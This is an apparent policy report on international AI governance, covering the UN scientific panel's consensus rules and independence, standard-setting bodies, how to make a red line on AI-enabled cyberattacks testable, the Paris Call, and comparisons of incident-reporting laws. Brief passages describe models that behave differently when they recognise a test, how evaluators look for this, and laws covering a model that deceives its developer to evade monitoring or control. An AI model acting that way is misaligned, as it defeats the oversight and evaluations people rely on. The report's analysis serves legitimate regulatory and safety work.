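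The UN Panel gave governments no role in approving its text, but the text was still cautious. Ressa told governments in June to expect "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center". Government approval therefore can't be the only reason scientific assessments understate risk.

The rule for agreement can greatly affect how a report presents its experts' views. Suppose that 40 experts estimate the chance of a certain disaster within ten years, and their lowest estimate is 1%, the median is 10% and the highest is 40%. All 40 could sign a statement that the chance is at least 1%, or one that it is at most 40%. Printing only the first statement would make the group look calm, while printing only the second would make it look alarmed. Publishing the range and the median would be more informative and probably take less negotiation.

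Bengio and Ressa have described the Panel's rule differently. In June, Bengio said that members sometimes kept to points on which a sufficient majority agreed, and that nobody could veto the majority's view. In July, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". Each member could refuse to sign off on the finished report and have the disagreement stated at the end, but none did. They may all have agreed, or some may have had doubts about a paragraph but thought it excessive to reject the whole report. Letting members sign off on each chapter separately would help show which was the case.

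On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative urged the AI panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the procedure. In June, Britain asked again whether the methodology would be public. The IPCC's rules come from a plenary of its member governments. For the AI panel, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that does not establish how the panel should set its rules.

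### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

Tucker and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism a week after the preliminary report. They object that the Panel expects the public to trust its members as scientists without showing how it protects their independence. They do not accuse any member of dishonesty, and they state that the gaps in disclosure are not evidence of capture by donors.

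Part of the criticism concerns the report's evidence. The report warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet its claims about AI's capabilities rely heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The Panel could hardly have avoided such material, since its mandate limits it to existing research, much of which comes from industry. But it could have marked the findings that depend on developers' evidence and explained how it took the source into account.

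The critics also argue that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as some of its best-known members do in their own research, and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth. This is harder to judge. Security, systems and the environment together make up only one of the report's seven domains, and Bengio told governments that the whole Panel chose the seven for their relevance to policy. But he did not explain how it decided which findings to emphasise, so outsiders cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or who sits on the Panel.

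The resolution does not provide for states to approve the Panel's findings, and the UN's FAQ rules out review by the UN. The critics who call it unclear whether states can filter the findings are therefore too pessimistic on this point. Governments can still apply pressure less directly, because the General Assembly may decide at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue. That review comes a few months after the next annual report and well before the members' terms end in February 2029.

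Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its method, including what counts as consensus, and to present competing views where members disagree. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when a member must withdraw. These requests are sensible and mostly easy to meet. Their call for records of the deliberations is more doubtful, because a scientist from an authoritarian country may speak less freely if their government can read who said what. To reduce that risk, the Panel could publish the arguments without the names.

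The Panel does not seem to have answered the article directly, but it had addressed related concerns three weeks earlier, when the EU asked how it manages conflicts of interest. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that members raise any concern about undue influence openly within the Panel, and that dissent "stays visible". These safeguards may work well, but they operate inside the Panel, where the public cannot check them. The preliminary report does not show any dissent, and notes only that no member endorses every point.

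The dispute grew in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties do not show that a donor changed a finding, but readers could have weighed them when the report appeared if the members' declarations had been public since February.

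The critics also have connections of their own. Dignum sat on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Notes below the article disclose both facts, so readers can take them into account.

### Experts from industry

Companies know about failed safeguards, incidents and unreleased models long before anyone publishes a paper on them. An expert from a frontier developer can warn colleagues that a published claim is out of date or that a proposed test can't be run.

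For a body like the UN Panel, this advantage is smaller than it looks, because employees usually owe their companies confidentiality and the Panel is allowed to assess only existing research. A company expert might therefore know that a sentence is wrong but not be free to explain why, and the other members would have to trust the expert or ignore the warning. Oweke adds that some Panel members' employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Members can also pass information from the Panel to their employers, which is why the EU wanted to know how the Panel keeps those employers out of its deliberations.

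Excluding company staff would not remove the industry's influence either, since industry also funds much of the AI research at universities.

While states were still negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle course. A separate advisory council would bring in large and small developers and the companies that use their systems, and a second council would bring in civil society. Working groups could also include up to three experts with ties to industry. The councils are the more convincing part of the proposal, because they would let companies contribute what they know without becoming authors, while three industry experts would be a large share of a group the size of the UN Panel's.

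How strictly a body should limit its members' ties to industry depends on what the body does. If it only assesses evidence, a few experts from companies can do only limited harm, provided they withdraw from work on passages about their employers. If it recommends the threshold at which a developer must stop, people who work for that developer should give evidence in writing and leave the decision to others.

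### Three memberships for setting standards

The founders of a standard-setting body also have to decide which countries to include. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible groups. The ratings are the paper's own judgements, and "speed" includes how quickly a group can revise its standards.

| Membership | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
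|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, through the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Common terms; rules that let systems work together |

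The inclusive committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members in 2024. It typically revises a standard every five years, which is far too slow for rules about frontier models. It is rated low for expertise because its members are general standards organisations that ask national industry for technical advice. Companies can therefore gain influence even where they have no seat. The paper suggests that safety institutes should advise the national delegations instead.

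Political changes since then have altered the case for the two smaller groups. The paper rated the Seoul signatories highly for speed because they were like-minded, but the United States now rejects international AI rules that several of the others want. The group built around the United States and China seemed more speculative in 2024, but the two governments' plan for an AI incident channel is close to the kind of standard the paper recommended for them.

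A group built around the United States and China best suits a narrow remit on frontier models. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A red line that both countries enforced would cover most of the developers able to cross it, while thresholds from the Seoul group would leave out China's developers. But the two powers could choose a line that suits them and leave everyone else exposed to the remaining risk.

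A body with a broad remit needs an inclusive membership. Standards on testing in local languages, reporting harm or sharing access affect every country, and many of the relevant facts are known only locally. These subjects also change more slowly than the capabilities of frontier models, so the delay that comes with an inclusive membership does less damage.

The paper treats the three groups as compatible. A small group could write a standard quickly and submit it to the ISO/IEC committee, where other countries could change it. If those countries had no real chance to do so, the standard would have only the legitimacy of the small group that wrote it.

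### Rival organisations and the cost of taking part

Governments that are unhappy with one body's membership can start another. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. As host, China could have much more influence there than on a UN panel where it can have at most two members. The organisation might give poorer countries useful access to technology and training. If it also wrote its own safety tests, developers could face competing standards.

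The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the summer of 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Costa Rica, which helped lead the negotiations on the UN Panel, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, so a country can join an American initiative without abandoning the UN's.

ITU, a UN agency, has taken the opposite approach to industry from the Panel. Its AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in July 2026, has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Commission's priority is getting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline connected. Companies gain customers when those people get access, so the executives have a conflict of interest, but a milder one than if they were setting safety thresholds.

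Each new body adds meetings that small governments struggle to attend. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, calls for a trust fund like the IPCC's. It would help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money take part in the Global Dialogue and similar talks. The UN resolution already encourages donors to offer travel support, but with a standing fund, participants would not have to depend on a new offer each time. The fund would need the same protections as the Panel's own funding, including published amounts and a bar on donors choosing the recipients. If its rules allowed, it could also pay universities to release Panel members from teaching, a cost that travel grants do not cover.

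## Turning a red line into a standard that can be tested

Once a body's members are appointed, they have to write a standard that other people can apply. Suppose they agree that AI must not give serious help in carrying out a severe cyberattack. Few governments would object to this rule, but a tester couldn't use it because it doesn't specify which attacks are severe, how much help is serious, or what a developer must do if its model breaks the rule.

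The Future Society reports that many experts at the Athens Roundtable, the conference that hosted the closed London session of December 2025, warned that red lines could remain symbolic unless someone can verify compliance by technical means. Their discussion of cyberattacks did not produce a usable rule. They called AI systems that plan and carry out attacks an unacceptable risk, but the red lines they discussed under that heading concerned hidden communication between AI systems and access to sensitive data, and neither would forbid a model from helping an attacker.

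To make a red line testable, drafters have to define the harm, set a threshold, choose a test, decide who runs it and with what access, and specify what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

### Step 1: define the harm

Drafters can define a severe attack by its results, its target or its method. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, uses results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A definition by target would cover any attack on a hospital or a power grid, whatever the loss. A definition by method might cover any attack that exploits a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

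Defining a red line on AI-enabled cyberattacks by their results comes closest to what people fear, but nobody can observe the results before an attack. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because the common databases of software flaws typically don't record its role. Targets are easier to identify, but a definition based on them would include even an attack that dims the lights for a minute. Methods are the easiest to test, but restricting them would cause the most trouble for defenders, who use the same methods to find and repair flaws.

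Drafters often mistake a capability for the harm itself. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, which lead to harm only in combination with an attacker and a vulnerable target. If drafters forbid models to find software flaws, hospital security teams will probably be the first to object, because they need to find flaws in order to fix them.

Drafters can also go wrong by counting each attack separately, because AI may make attacks more frequent without making any one larger. A thousand thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion in total, but none would come near a $1 billion limit. In this example, a workable definition would cover any attack that shuts down an essential service or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and would count a linked campaign as one attack.

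### Step 2: set a threshold

"Serious help" is similar to "meaningful uplift", a phrase used in the debate on biological weapons. Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with an AI system and what they could do without it. Jackson and colleagues accept that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern, but find that it lacks the numbers a regulator would need to enforce it consistently.

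A threshold that no test can measure is easy to miss in a draft, since everyone reads their own meaning into it. It becomes obvious when two competent evaluators disagree about whether the same results show that the model has crossed the line. Drafters can catch the problem early by giving several evaluators the draft and a set of invented results, and asking each for an independent verdict.

They have four main kinds of threshold to choose from:

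| Kind | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Training used more than a stated amount | Later models may reach the same ability with less |
| Capability | The model completes a simulated attack | It doesn't show how much harm would follow |
| Uplift | Novices succeed twice as often with the model | It needs trials with people, and a baseline |
| Risk | Expected severe attacks exceed a stated number | It depends on guesses about attackers |

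A risk threshold is the most logical choice because the rule is meant to limit risk. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The illustration below uses invented numbers and holds the damage per attack constant.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able to attack | 20 | 40 |
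| Attempts per group each year | 1 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Expected severe attacks per year | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A test that measured only success rates would show that the model doubled the danger, when the expected number of attacks had risen sixfold. But no test of a model can count the criminal groups that will take up hacking because of it. Experts estimate those figures, which probably depend on each other, since groups that could not attack before are likely to be less skilled than the rest. Ten such factors form 45 pairs, any of which may be linked. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that the factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified.

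Another method in their paper, a Bayesian network, does represent such links. It is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each connection. Its designers hope to tie responses, such as a pause in deployment, to the probabilities it produces. The standard form cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving their systems after an attack.

Neither method seems ready to be used alone to decide whether a company may release a model. It would be more practical to use risk estimates to set a capability threshold, and then test only for the capability. In this example, a model might cross the line if it completes a simulated attack on a well-defended network in at least 10% of attempts, without expert help.

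### Step 3: choose the test

Automatically marked written questions are the cheapest test. Sets of hacking exercises, such as Cybench and BountyBench, require the model to perform tasks, and a cyber range gives it a whole simulated network to attack. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants the AI system and compare their results with those of people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

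The UN Panel found that many tests are too easy for current models, a problem evaluators call saturation. In its guide *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of government institutes, tells evaluators of frontier models to look for saturation. The usual sign is a cluster of near-perfect scores. Saturation makes a ranking uninformative, but it is worse for a red line, because every new model crosses the threshold, including models that nobody considers dangerous, and regulators learn to ignore the result.

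Testing only part of an attack can also mislead evaluators. Suppose an attack has four stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain to succeed raises this to 12.5%. A model that raises every stage to 75% brings it to about 32%, even though a test of any single stage would show a smaller improvement.

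The standard should also set a minimum number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 20 attempts in a row about 12% of the time, and an evaluator might then report that it lacked the ability. With 50 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 0.5%. Without a minimum, evaluators with smaller budgets will tend to report more reassuring results, because each attempt on a realistic network takes time and computing power and they will run fewer of them.

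Evaluators can also underestimate a model by using it badly. When evaluators want to measure the upper limit of an ability, NAAIMES advises them to adjust their instructions over successive runs, for example to reduce refusals, and to record every change. If they don't make these adjustments, another team with better tools may get a far higher score from the same model.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, which the UN Panel also warned about. Participants at the Athens Roundtable said that researchers had already observed this in advanced systems. Evaluators can look for it by comparing the model's behaviour on an obvious test and on the same task presented as ordinary work, by reading its written reasoning for mentions of being tested, and by checking its behaviour after release. A large difference in behaviour between the two versions of the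 task is good evidence of a problem, but finding no difference is weaker evidence of safety because the model may have recognised both as tests.

A cyberattack standard needs more than one kind of test. Evaluators could screen models with inexpensive exercises, use a cyber range to test those that do well, and run uplift studies for the few near the threshold. Uplift studies may become harder to interpret over time. Jackson and colleagues expect that data on attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers adopt AI, and that researchers will have to recruit people to establish a baseline.

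### Step 4: decide who runs the test, and with what access

Developers know their own models best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad evaluation result. At the Athens Roundtable, there was strong consensus that evaluation before deployment should be compulsory and that the evaluators should be fully independent of the industry. But someone has to appoint these evaluators, pay them and give them access to the models.

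A government institute could do the work, or a regulator could hire a contractor, as the European Commission has done for cyber risks. Capgemini (2026), a French technology and consulting company, announced on 5 November that the Commission had chosen it to lead a consortium evaluating these risks in advanced models. Capgemini also sells AI services to businesses, so the conflict-of-interest rules for an advisory body's members would be useful here too.

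Athens participants discussed a third arrangement, a market of licensed private verifiers. Governments would set the safety outcomes and the acceptable level of risk. The verifiers would write the technical criteria and test models against them, and a company whose model failed could lose its operating licence. This sensibly leaves the political choice to governments and the engineering to specialists. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient, so the government should assign them.

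An independent evaluator with poor access can be worse than none, because the result looks more trustworthy than it is. An evaluator who can test only the public version of a model cannot tell whether a refusal means that the model lacks an ability or has only learned to decline. If the evaluator wrongly concludes that the ability is missing, the mistake is exposed when somebody removes the safeguards. Evaluators therefore need a version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and the version that customers will use, to measure how well the safeguards work. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the test without safeguards matters more, because users will be able to remove them.

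Evaluators also have to decide how much to publish. A detailed report on a successful attack helps attackers, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive details such as cyber datasets, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluator on the points that matter most, unless a second institute can see the full record.

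### Step 5: fix the response in advance

When a model crosses the threshold, a developer might offer it only to vetted security teams, add safeguards and test again, delay the release, or stop training. The standard has to specify which of these applies, who decides, how quickly, and what evidence would lift the restriction. Without a deadline, the developer could spend months disputing the result while customers use the model.

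Some responses work only at certain times. Nobody can recall published weights, so for open models the decision must come before release. A lower warning threshold would give the developer time to prepare. Athens participants suggested a similar approach for loss of control, in which stricter limits would take effect automatically at stated levels of capability.

The most damaging error is to let a company decide how to respond to a test result after seeing it, when the company would bear the cost of the response. Outsiders can recognise this error when a model reaches the threshold and the company changes the threshold instead of the model.

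### What companies did after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 addressed both the threshold and the response. Sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. These promises did not depend on the shared thresholds that ministers planned at the May summit, so each company could set its own.

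Companies have published frameworks which, according to Jackson and colleagues, define capabilities that would trigger measures such as a pause in deployment or tighter information security. The frameworks mostly define these capabilities qualitatively and often rely on fixed benchmarks to show when a model has reached them. Such benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but not how likely it is to cause harm or whether the company's safeguards are proportionate to the danger.

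In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its commitment never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were sufficient. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a founder of the Global Call, calls this the company's flagship promise in *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*. The commitment had put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to stop if the evidence was missing.

A serious argument for such a change is that a company that stops alone may lose its position to competitors with weaker safeguards, and the world may be no safer. But this is an argument for a common threshold with the same consequences for everyone, which governments have not set.

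The episode also weakens one of the more practical proposals from participants in the Athens Roundtable, which was that regulators measure whether companies keep to their own frameworks. The Future Society gives Anthropic's framework as an example, and Anthropic changed it less than three months later. Checking whether a company follows its published policy doesn't protect anyone for long if the company is free to rewrite the policy.

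### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 was another opportunity to agree on common limits. It has three commitments.

1. Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools and results.
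2. Everyone in the AI industry is responsible according to their role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation, and have mechanisms for shutting models down.
3. Signatories will share information on serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

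Compared with the five steps, the Call is strongest on procedure and has nothing on thresholds.

| Step | What signatories accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Cyber and CBRN misuse and loss of control are priorities | How severe the harm must be |
| Threshold | Nothing | Any common limit |
| Test | Common methods and technical standards | The tests themselves |
| Evaluator and access | Qualified independent evaluators | When developers must admit them, and to what |
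| Response | Shutdown mechanisms and alerts | When to use the shutdown |

Its qualifications weaken several of these promises. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company that has never admitted outside evaluators could claim to comply by changing nothing. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", which is harder to criticise because a developer cannot switch off copies of an open model on other people's computers. On incidents, signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

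The published versions differ on the areas in which the signatories see an urgent need for results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's text add verification. This may be no more than a late edit, but the inconsistency is awkward because verification is the part of a standard that companies and rival governments are most likely to resist.

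The list of signatories kept changing too, which probably explains some of the differences between published versions. The Canadian government's list of 9 November, with six countries and four civil society organisations, was still open to new names. The Dutch list of nine countries dates from the next day, and Macron's count of 18 national leaders came two weeks later. Anyone who cites the Call as evidence of support should therefore give the list's date. The number of companies barely changed over the same period, although most of the duties that could prevent a cyberattack fall on developers.

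The day after the signing, Stanciuc reported CeSIA's objection that the Call lacks force because it sets no common limits on risk. After the Indian summit in February, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had already argued for an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would set common red lines and verify compliance with them. CeSIA expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It also has a professional interest in testing. Its director, Segerie, lists work in *CV Segerie 2026* as an official evaluator of manipulation risks for the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

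CeSIA is still right about the text, and Anthropic's change of policy supports CeSIA's view of voluntary promises. But a common limit would have achieved little by itself, because if each developer measured "serious help" with its own test, all of them could report that they were below the limit. It was reasonable for the Paris signatories to begin with methods, but they were wrong not to set a date for moving on to limits, particularly after governments had missed the date they set in Seoul.

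### What the evaluation network agreed

The Paris signatories expect part of the common method to come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

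After workshops in San Diego in December 2025, the network published its areas of agreement in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat them.
- Match the test to its purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its performance in normal use.
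- Check quality, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- State the uncertainty and design tests whose results apply outside the laboratory.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Following these eight points would prevent several of the errors described above. For instance, a report that stated its uncertainty would show that 20 failed attempts prove little. But all eight are about how to measure capability, so they don't define how much is too much.

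Network members and companies also left five questions open: whether an evaluation should begin with a risk model (an account of how the ability could lead to real harm), which measurements to put first when money is short, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of a model alone. The members do agree that evaluators should test whole systems. These tests are crucial for assessing cyberattack risk, because an attacker will connect the model to hacking tools and let it work for hours.

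The American government describes the agreement more cautiously. NIST, which houses the American institute, calls the consensus "preliminary" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It also says the institute's aims in the network include reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. China is not a member, and these stated aims will not encourage Chinese developers to treat the network's methods as neutral.

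In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, which covers automated evaluations. The guide helps outside evaluators choose and run existing tests, mostly of capabilities. It does not cover tests of safeguards, evaluations of agents, studies of human uplift, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. A cyberattack standard would need nearly all of these. The omissions are deliberate, and the guide refers readers to other work on several of them, but founders cannot rely on it alone for testing.

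Progress on the open questions has been uneven. According to AISI, the network will focus next on agents. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems. To set priorities, France's institute recommends that evaluators first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. This advice is useful for red lines because if no result would lead a government to restrict a model, the money for the test would be better spent elsewhere.

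### One prohibition, many procedures

The Athens participants discussed unacceptable risks in seven areas, only one of which was cyberattacks. Most of the others are among the six that recurred at the Global Call's workshops, but AI control of critical infrastructure is not.

Red lines are hard to test for different reasons. Participants saw no natural place for a threshold on self-improvement, because companies already use AI to help train AI and the process is continuous. For weapons, an inspector can confirm that a person approved a strike but not that the person thought about it. A rule that AI may recommend actions on a power grid but never carry them out alone is easier to check, since an inspector can examine which commands the system has permission to give. But an operator who approves every recommendation without reading it would still defeat the rule's purpose.

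Each subject therefore needs its own definition of harm, threshold and tests, but much of the rest can be shared. Evaluators need a licence or an official appointment, secure access to models and rules on conflicts of interest, whether they test for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The same channels can carry incident reports and employees' warnings, and the same authority can order a developer to suspend a model.

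The first red line therefore takes the most work, and adding a second takes much less. A body that adopts only the prohibition on cyberattacks still has to recommend standards for testing, disclosure, reporting and enforcement, most of which appear on the usual list of broad measures. Its document will not be short, although it can leave out some subjects that a broad remit would cover, such as jobs and copyright.

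## Comparing a proposed standard with existing AI rules

A body that recommends a ban on severe AI-enabled cyberattacks will probably also want developers to report them. Several governments already require such reports. If the drafters add another duty without studying the existing ones, a company may have to describe the same attack to four authorities by four deadlines while it is still trying to stop it. Drafters can help prevent this with a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement of one framework to its counterpart in another and shows the gaps.

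### How to make a crosswalk

Drafters start by splitting each text into single duties, so that every row has one actor, one action and one condition. "Developers must assess and report serious risks" is two duties, because a developer could do one without the other. The drafters then match duties by what somebody actually has to do, whatever the headings, and mark each existing rule against the proposed one:

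| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equal | Anyone who complies with either rule complies with both |
| Stricter | Complying with the existing rule is enough to comply with the proposed one, but not the reverse |
| Weaker | Complying with the proposed rule is enough to comply with the existing one, but not the reverse |
| Absent | The existing text has no such duty |

Some pairs fit none of these marks because each rule requires something the other doesn't. Usually the row still contains more than one duty and needs to be split again. If splitting it doesn't help, the conflict probably comes from a definition, and the drafters should compare the definitions before they change the duties.

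According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of a Global Dialogue session in July 2026, Syed Ahmed of Infosys said the company had tried using an AI model to map AI rules to each other. Infosys is an IT company that has to follow such rules in many countries. The model matched rules that had the same broad intent but different content. For example, Ahmed said an ISO standard uses "transparency" to mean that people can explain a model's behaviour, while the EU's AI Act uses it to mean having evidence such as system logs. He advised making the comparison more specific by going two or three levels down, to the individual controls.

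Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said Japan is working with Southeast Asian countries to map the G7's Hiroshima framework against the region's own, and has found many more commonalities than gaps. He attributed many of the gaps to social and cultural differences.

Both accounts may be right, because the number of matches depends on how finely the drafters split the texts. Two frameworks that require incident reports match perfectly in a table with one row for reporting. If the table has separate rows for who reports, what counts as an incident, who receives the report and when it is due, they may not match at all.

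### The texts most worth comparing

The choice of texts depends on the proposed standard, but a crosswalk on frontier AI will usually need several of these:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it adds to a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; duties for general-purpose models apply, while those for high-risk systems are deferred | Binding duties that increase with risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Detailed duties for the most capable models |
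| US federal policy | Voluntary testing before release; broader bills in draft | Evaluation for national security |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same, with a shorter deadline |
| Chinese rules | Several separate binding measures | Registration of algorithms and labelling of AI content |
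| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and safety duties in a single law |
| Hiroshima code and reporting framework | Voluntary | Comparable public answers from companies |
| OECD AI Principles | Not binding | Shared vocabulary and general aims |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; companies can seek certification | Management processes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Practical tasks for finding, measuring and managing risk |

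The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) is closely tied to binding law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents, but it gives few details. The Code's safety and security chapter supplies them. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

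The Hiroshima code, which the G7 countries adopted in 2023, is not legally binding. In its eleven actions, the G7 countries ask developers of advanced AI to assess and reduce risks, share information about incidents and disclose how they manage risk. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about these actions and publish their answers. Readers can compare the answers, but they must rely on the companies' own accounts of what happens in practice.

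American rules are the least settled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 federal order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models before release. States have gone further. Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS reports that the Illinois law requires outside evaluation.

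Congress may override all three. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want to override state laws, but would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Drafters should date every column of a crosswalk, because a new federal law could make the state columns obsolete.

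### One reporting duty in three texts

Suppose an advisory body proposes that developers report serious AI incidents to a public authority. The EU Code, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act all contain a version of this duty. The New York entries below come from the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) and *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026). Each threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training a model.

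| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations; the EU can also designate smaller models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
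| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
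| First report | Seven items | Four items | The same four items |
| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Optional amendments | Optional amendments |

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their computing figures secret.

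The four kinds of critical safety incident in the two state laws are narrower than the phrase suggests:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. The laws define this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, through help with weapons, certain unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model evading control.
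3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Applying the three texts to invented incidents shows where they differ:

| Incident | EU Code | California | New York | Earliest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
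| An unsupervised model attacks a power grid, permanently disabling part of it and causing $2 billion in damage | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | 5 days | Not covered | Not covered | 5 days |
| A model escapes its developer's control and one person dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| A user dies after following a chatbot's advice | 10 days | Not covered | Not covered | 10 days |
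| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, raising the risk of catastrophe; no harm yet | No clear category | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The EU Code's rules on reporting serious incidents cover more kinds of harm than the California and New York laws do, but the state laws cover dangerous deception before it harms anyone, so neither is simply stricter or weaker than the Code. New York's usual deadline is stricter than California's, and their reporting rules are otherwise almost identical. If the crosswalk had only one row for "report serious incidents", it would miss these differences and count all three texts as equal.

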